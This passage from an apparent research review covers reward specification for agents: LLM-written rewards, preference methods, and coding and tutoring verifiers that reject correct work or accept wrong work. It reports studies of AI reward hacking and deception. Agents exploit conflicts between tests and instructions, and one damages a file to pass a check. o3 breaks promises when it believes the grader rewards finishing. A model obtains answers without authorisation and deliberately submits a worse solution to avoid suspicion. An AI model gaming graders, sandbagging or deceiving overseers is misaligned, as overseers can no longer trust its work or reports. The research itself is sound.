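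How people taught also depended on how the student responded. In a second pilot, with a small physical robot, some students couldn't reply. Their teachers mostly gave commands one at a time and rarely explained when each applied. When students could choose from a few set phrases, such as "I didn't understand", teachers asked more questions and tested what the student had learned. A student that responds may get a better specification from the same teacher.

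### When a language model writes the reward

A teacher can now describe a task in words and have a language model write the reward function. In Eureka, an early system of this kind, the model writes several candidates, a learner trains on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Eureka and two similar systems produce rewards that match or surpass those of human experts.

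Such comparisons usually start from a task that someone has already defined. *RDA* (2026), for example, uses a success test supplied with each benchmark, and the human rewards in its comparison are the benchmark developers' hints for reaching that success. A model that beats those hints has written better guidance. Booth and colleagues' experts failed in a different way, because the hints they added changed the definition of success. Qian and colleagues also started from a defined task, telling their model that a programmer had already specified the task reward and that it should only add rewards for the user's preferences.

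Eureka also uses trial and error, but works faster than people do. If the model selects rewards by how well one learning algorithm performs with them, the rewards may suit only that algorithm, as can happen with human-written rewards.

Models make mistakes too, particularly on the first attempt. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied gridworld tasks in which success is rare. They found that models failed mainly by adding rewards that overwhelmed the task, which they call "reward flooding", or by misunderstanding what something in the environment's code meant. Giving the model diagnostics from training and a list of typical failures, then asking it to fix its reward, raised success from 2.3% to 97.6% on a task with a locked door and from 31.2% to 86.7% on one with a key and a corridor, though results varied a lot between training runs. *Large Language Model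 Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) similarly gives the model direct measurements of which actions the rewards favour, so that it doesn't have to guess why training failed.

### Asking people to compare outcomes

These repairs need some way to tell that training has failed, and for many tasks only the teacher can judge that. Most people can easily say that a parked car is better than a crashed one, even if they couldn't write a reward function that ranks them that way. Several recent methods therefore ask people to judge behaviour and use a program to work out the reward values.

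*How ICPL Addresses the Core Problem of RL Reward Design* describes ICPL, a method in which a language model writes several reward functions and a learner trains on each. A person watches videos of the results and picks the best and the worst, and the model uses these choices to write new reward functions. Because the person judges whole attempts, they don't need to work out how rewards add up. But they can judge only what the videos show, so they would not notice if a reward function failed in some other layout.

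*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) addresses the separate problem that people may not know exactly what they want until they think about it. A language model prompts them to comment on examples of an agent's behaviour and explain their reasons. A second model then uses the conversation to evaluate new behaviour. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9–12% more accurate than the same approach without the reflective conversation.

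Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more systematic process for non-experts. The teacher first lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time" and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The teacher then chooses measurable outcomes for these objectives, such as trip duration, and removes any that overlap. Finally, the teacher compares imaginary outcomes, two at a time, and a program uses these preferences to set the weights.

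Suppose the program asks whether the teacher would rather save ten minutes or five dollars. If the teacher chooses the money, a dollar must be worth more to them than two minutes, so the program can rule out every set of weights that implies otherwise. It picks each question to rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes.

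Shi and Knox present the process and its mathematics but do not test it on people. They count it as an advantage that a teacher's answers can never contradict one another, because every question concerns only weights that are still possible. But this also means that one careless answer may permanently rule out the right weights, and no later answer would reveal the mistake.

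## How are tasks specified to language-model agents, and where do the specifications fail?

People who train language-model agents usually write an instruction in ordinary language and a verifier, a program or model that checks the finished work and turns the result into a reward, rather than choosing reward values one by one. The agent has to work out from the instruction what the verifier will accept. Recent audits show that it often can't, and that many verifiers also accept work that doesn't follow the instruction.

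### The parts of an agent task

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard test for agents that work by typing commands, has 89 hand-made tasks. Each task is a folder containing a written instruction, a container for the agent to work in, a set of tests, a reference solution and metadata, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

Tasks used for training have much the same parts. The table shows two such tasks. The coding task, `dvc-3490`, comes from SWE-Gym, a collection built from real bug reports on GitHub. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this collection for errors. The tutoring task comes from *Learning What to Change*, in which Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look after a student's files and records.

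| | Coding task | Tutoring task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A bug report | A request for a three-day review plan on statistical charts, saved to a file, with no reminders |
| Start state | The project's code before the fix | A saved copy of the student's files, profile, study log and reminders |
| Reward | 1 if every hidden test passes, otherwise 0 | A score from 0 to 1, based on a private contract |
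| Termination | The agent hands in its changes or runs out of budget | The agent finishes its reply or runs out of budget |
| Trace | The developers' own fix | A reference answer |

Termination conditions and example traces work differently here than in a gridworld. The agent usually ends the episode itself by handing in its work, so it has to judge when the task is done. In Fasel and colleagues' language, the Trainer checked whether the task was done after every step. The developers' fix is barely a trace, since it records the finished code and none of the steps that led to it. The agent never sees the fix, but task builders use it to check that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, which proves that the reward can be earned.

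The instruction is a fifth source of information. It is formally part of the start state, because it is among the first things the agent observes. But it also describes success, so it can contradict the tests. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw little reason to hide a reward function's code from a learner, but builders of coding tasks hide the tests, because an agent that could read them could write code that passes them and does nothing else. When the tests are hidden, the instruction and the existing code must convey everything the tests require.

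One of the hidden tests for `dvc-3490` relies on a private method and a private flag from the developers' solution, neither of which appears in the bug report. An agent that fixes the bug in another way gets a reward of 0.

The instruction, tests and reference solution can also all be inconsistent with one another. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the benchmark DeepSWE in which a program has to accept output destinations written like `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The instruction doesn't specify what to do if the file name contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many agents' solutions don't, and no test checks it. Yao and colleagues count this as a fault in the instruction and suggest adding a sentence about splitting only at the first colon.

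### A contract for what may change

The tutoring student leaves two things out of the request, the goal of the review and the time available each day. If the agent asks, a scripted student answers that the goal is to tell histograms from bar charts and that there are 35 minutes a day. The contract then checks that the agent

- asked for both facts before saving the plan,
- saved the plan in the right place,
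- left the reminders alone, and
- didn't record the planned study as work already done.

A separate language model judges whether the plan fits the goal and the 35 minutes. Many different plans can pass. The agent must ask before saving, so the order of its actions matters, and the contract works partly like a reward machine whose state the agent can't see.

Wang and colleagues combine the checks into one reward at the end of the episode:

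$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

T is the share of required effects that the agent achieved, P is the share of ordering and process rules it followed, and J is the judge's score for content. C is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change, such as recording study that never happened, and 0 otherwise. If the agent saves a plan without asking about time, and scores T = 1, P = 0.75 and J = 0.6, its reward is about 0.79. If it also logs the plan as completed study, C is 1 and its reward is 0, however good the plan is.

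This gate is stronger than the crash penalties that Knox and colleagues criticised, because good work cannot outweigh a violation within the same episode. But it is weaker than the strict priority for safety that Shakerinava and colleagues studied, because scores are averaged across episodes. An agent that scores 1 in nine episodes and 0 in a tenth, where it corrupts a record, averages 0.9, which beats a harmless agent that always scores 0.8.

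Before training, the model Qwen3.8-27B produced good teaching material in 169 of 180 attempts, but 77 of those 169 still failed because it mishandled the records or worked in the wrong order. A judge that read only the text would have missed nearly all of these failures. Training cut such failures to 23 of 168 and raised the overall success rate, weighted by task type, from 51% to 81%.

The agent mostly learned not to make unnecessary edits. When a student only wanted an explanation, success rose from 13 of 30 attempts to 30 of 30, because the agent stopped updating the student's profile without evidence. On diagnostic feedback, which requires updating some records after reading others, it succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts both before and after. Success fell from 6 of 6 attempts to 4 of 6 on requests to change a profile, and by the same amount on requests to change a reminder. Six attempts are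 too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits an agent that has become a little too reluctant to change records. Wang and colleagues point out that one reward for a whole episode makes it hard to learn which edits were justified. They didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

### Tests that fail correct work

Zhang and colleagues examined how often hidden tests resemble the one in `dvc-3490`. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare every check in SWE-Gym's tests with the corresponding bug report. If either model flagged a check as possibly requiring a detail an agent couldn't have known, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the report but differed in that detail. The researchers counted an error only if such a fix actually failed the tests.

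By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) have tests that fail correct work. About half of these cases involve behaviour that the bug report doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth. Many of these tests work well for their original purpose of protecting one fix from later changes. They make poor rewards because an agent has to guess details of a fix it has never seen.

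Running the code shows whether an alternative fix fails a test, but a model still has to judge whether that fix is reasonable. Two of the researchers therefore reviewed 45 suspect checks without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the report nor the code determined the required detail, so the 55% may be somewhat too high.

The errors are most common in the tasks that look hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests reject correct work in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who takes a zero success rate in this sample as a sign of difficulty will therefore usually be wrong. Labels from human annotators in an earlier project show a similar gap between the two groups, 61% against 21%.

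*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a project on reviving old software, reports 28 defects in the project's own verifiers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. They recommend suspecting the verifier whenever several separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the expected answer.

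That pattern is a useful warning sign but not proof, because *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also found it when five training runs had all learned the same wrong convention.

### Tests that pass wrong work

Tests can also accept a wrong patch, which is harder to notice because people rarely investigate a success. In one SWE-Gym task, for the data library pandas, a model's patch passes every original test but ignores an existing option called `into=`. Zhang and colleagues looked for such patches by writing short programs that behave identically on the original code and the developers' fix but differently on the model's patch. They confirmed that 26% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. They couldn't determine whether another 37% were correct, and their method misses patches that fix only part of the bug.

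Yao and colleagues audited attempts by leading models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt that had passed, an agent listed the instruction's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the attempt seemed to violate. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent then discarded tests that required more than the instruction did. Of 4,487 passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

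Three of the five benchmarks, DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, were built to avoid weak tests. The other two were SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks professional developers had screened. Even so, Zhang and colleagues note that strengthened tests from another project reject a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

Most kinds of agent task have this problem to some degree. *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately flawed work through the official verifiers of several benchmarks and found them more often too lenient than too strict. It confirmed errors in 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 6 of 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0. In τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 33 of 146 tasks accept a result that is only nearly right, and another 24 have a database check that an agent passes by doing nothing.

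These figures depend heavily on what an auditor counts as wrong. New tests modelled on the reference solution can reject programs that differ from it harmlessly, so Yao and colleagues wrote theirs from the instruction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined all 2,821 suspect passes from one part of its experiment. The share confirmed as wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as the researchers tightened their definition of a wrong program. In many of the other cases, the stricter tests were at fault.

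Many wrong passes come from agents that overlooked a case, so the share of wrong passes is not a rate of cheating either. In one DeepSWE task, an agent wrote code that copies values into a list in reverse order, which fails only when the values come from that same list. In another, an agent deliberately damaged a file to meet a size requirement, and the tests missed the damage because they compared only lengths. Both solutions passed and received a reward of 1 from the verifier, so training would reinforce the deliberate trick as strongly as the honest mistake.

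Sometimes the tests contradict the instruction, so an agent that passes has followed the tests rather than the person who set the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents exploit such conflicts.

### What a wrong reward teaches

Both training projects use GRPO, one of the methods that score each attempt against others at the same task. Each attempt i gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes its actions more or less likely:

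$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

Here R̄ is the average reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. Suppose eight patches all fix a bug, but only three happen to use the function name that a hidden test requires. The average reward is 0.375 and s is about 0.52, so those three patches get an advantage of 1.2 and the other five get −0.7. The model learns to prefer that name and to avoid five correct fixes. If none of the eight had used the name, the model would have learned nothing.

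Flawed tasks do less damage when the model never solves them than when it sometimes does. Zhang and colleagues traced three training runs and found that flawed tasks the model never solved made up 11% of the groups but almost never affected the model. Flawed tasks it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from. Developers often drop tasks with a zero success rate, which removes the flawed tasks that have almost no effect and keeps the ones from which the model learns something wrong.

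The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on tasks from other projects. Averaged over three runs, training on audited tasks of matched difficulty gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks without auditing the rest did not improve scores on average. The gain from auditing is modest, but the two sets shared 314 tasks, so it came from replacing fewer than 200.

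The researchers added 493 tests to 143 tasks, which caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. Training with the added tests didn't detectably change scores on the held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks also have lenient tests, which could have hidden a real improvement. But the model trained with the added tests had apparently not learned to write better patches. When the researchers used those tests to grade patches from the model trained without them, that model's reward fell by roughly 13 points, about as much as the other model's had.

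This doesn't show that lenient tests are harmless. Three-quarters of the wrong patches still earned a reward, the model was small, and each run lasted only 80 steps. A theoretical analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests instead that accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting correct work, because it can stall learning or make it collapse, while rejecting correct work mainly delays learning.

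### Learning what the grader wants

An agent that earns rewards from many imperfect verifiers could learn to work out what the grader checks and do that, a more general strategy than any one trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It resembles the CoinRun learner's habit of running to the right. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that tries to do the task properly.

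To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote a large set of fictional documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A matching set claimed the reverse.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task, in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

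Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less informative, because capable models may disbelieve it or recognise the test. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
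|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. It kept its promises mainly when it believed honesty was to its advantage.

Across 14 coding tests, models also shifted towards trivial style preferences that they believed the grader held, such as which quotation marks to use. This shift tended to grow during training, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents contrasted the preferences of two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the shift stayed roughly flat. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

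Models sometimes show the same tendency in their written reasoning. On tests designed to bring it out, two o3 versions reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

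Simple arithmetic shows how training could spread such a habit. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of a, while the rest earn b. The expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b. If training adjusts the log-odds of p to raise this, the push towards the habit is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(a-b)$$

If the habit adds 0.1 to the reward, the push is about 0.001 when p is 1% and 0.025 when p is 50%, so the habit grows slowly at first and then faster. A habit that helps a little in every environment can get this push in all of them, unlike a skill that helps in only one.

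Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. Arguments about why traits spread during training have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them.

Not every model trained on verifiers shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 as part of a course and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. One null result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 findings, but it means we shouldn't assume that training with verifiers automatically produces the effect.

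### Which remedies work?

Varying the training environments, which helped the CoinRun learner, is the most doubtful remedy for reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward in every environment, so training it in new ones would not change it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary would fail too, because it looks for situations where the learner earns less reward than it could. If the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker earns more than a model that does what the developers intended.

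Better verifiers reduce the number of such mistakes. Their measured benefits so far are the two or three points gained from audited tasks and the tutoring agent's much larger gain on a benchmark with the same tools and kinds of task as its training. Thorough auditing is expensive, but tests can be reused. Yao and colleagues audited a random sample of attempts and ran each new test on all the other agents' attempts at the same task. On three benchmarks, this found 72% of the attempts that had wrongly passed, for 15% of the cost.

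Clearer instructions can greatly improve an agent's success on individual tasks. Adding one sentence to the SWE-Gym task `moto-4846` raised a model's success from zero to seven attempts in eight. Across all the tasks that Zhang and colleagues repaired this way, success rose by an average of 2.1 attempts in eight, while it didn't change on tasks they left alone. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks, which required that the new wording not reveal the solution and that the repaired task pass a second audit. The audited training set included only 42 repaired tasks, so its advantage came mostly from removing bad tasks.

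An instruction can also be changed to match a flawed reward. Inoculation prompting explicitly permits, in the training prompt, the behaviour that the verifier mistakenly rewards, so the model isn't disobeying when it takes the shortcut. According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that training on obvious cheating made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting only partly reduces this wider misbehaviour, and it can have unwanted effects of its own.

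OpenAI added good examples instead of removing bad ones. It mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare into an ordinary training run. This training used realistic situations in health, law, engineering and other fields. The resulting model did better on evaluations of those traits and on evaluations of reward hacking and deception.

Finally, agents can be given a way to report a faulty specification or ask about an unclear one. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove it correct, lets them submit a machine-checked proof that the task itself is broken, for example because no program could meet the specification or because the reference solution violates it. Its developers used such proofs to repair the benchmark. Ordinary instructions rarely allow a proof, but an agent can still ask for clarification. On a set of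 tasks, most of which left out something essential, the tutoring agent succeeded in 0 of 21 attempts before training and 16 of 21 after training that also penalised needless questions. It could always ask a scripted student, but an agent working alone from an old bug report has nobody to ask.
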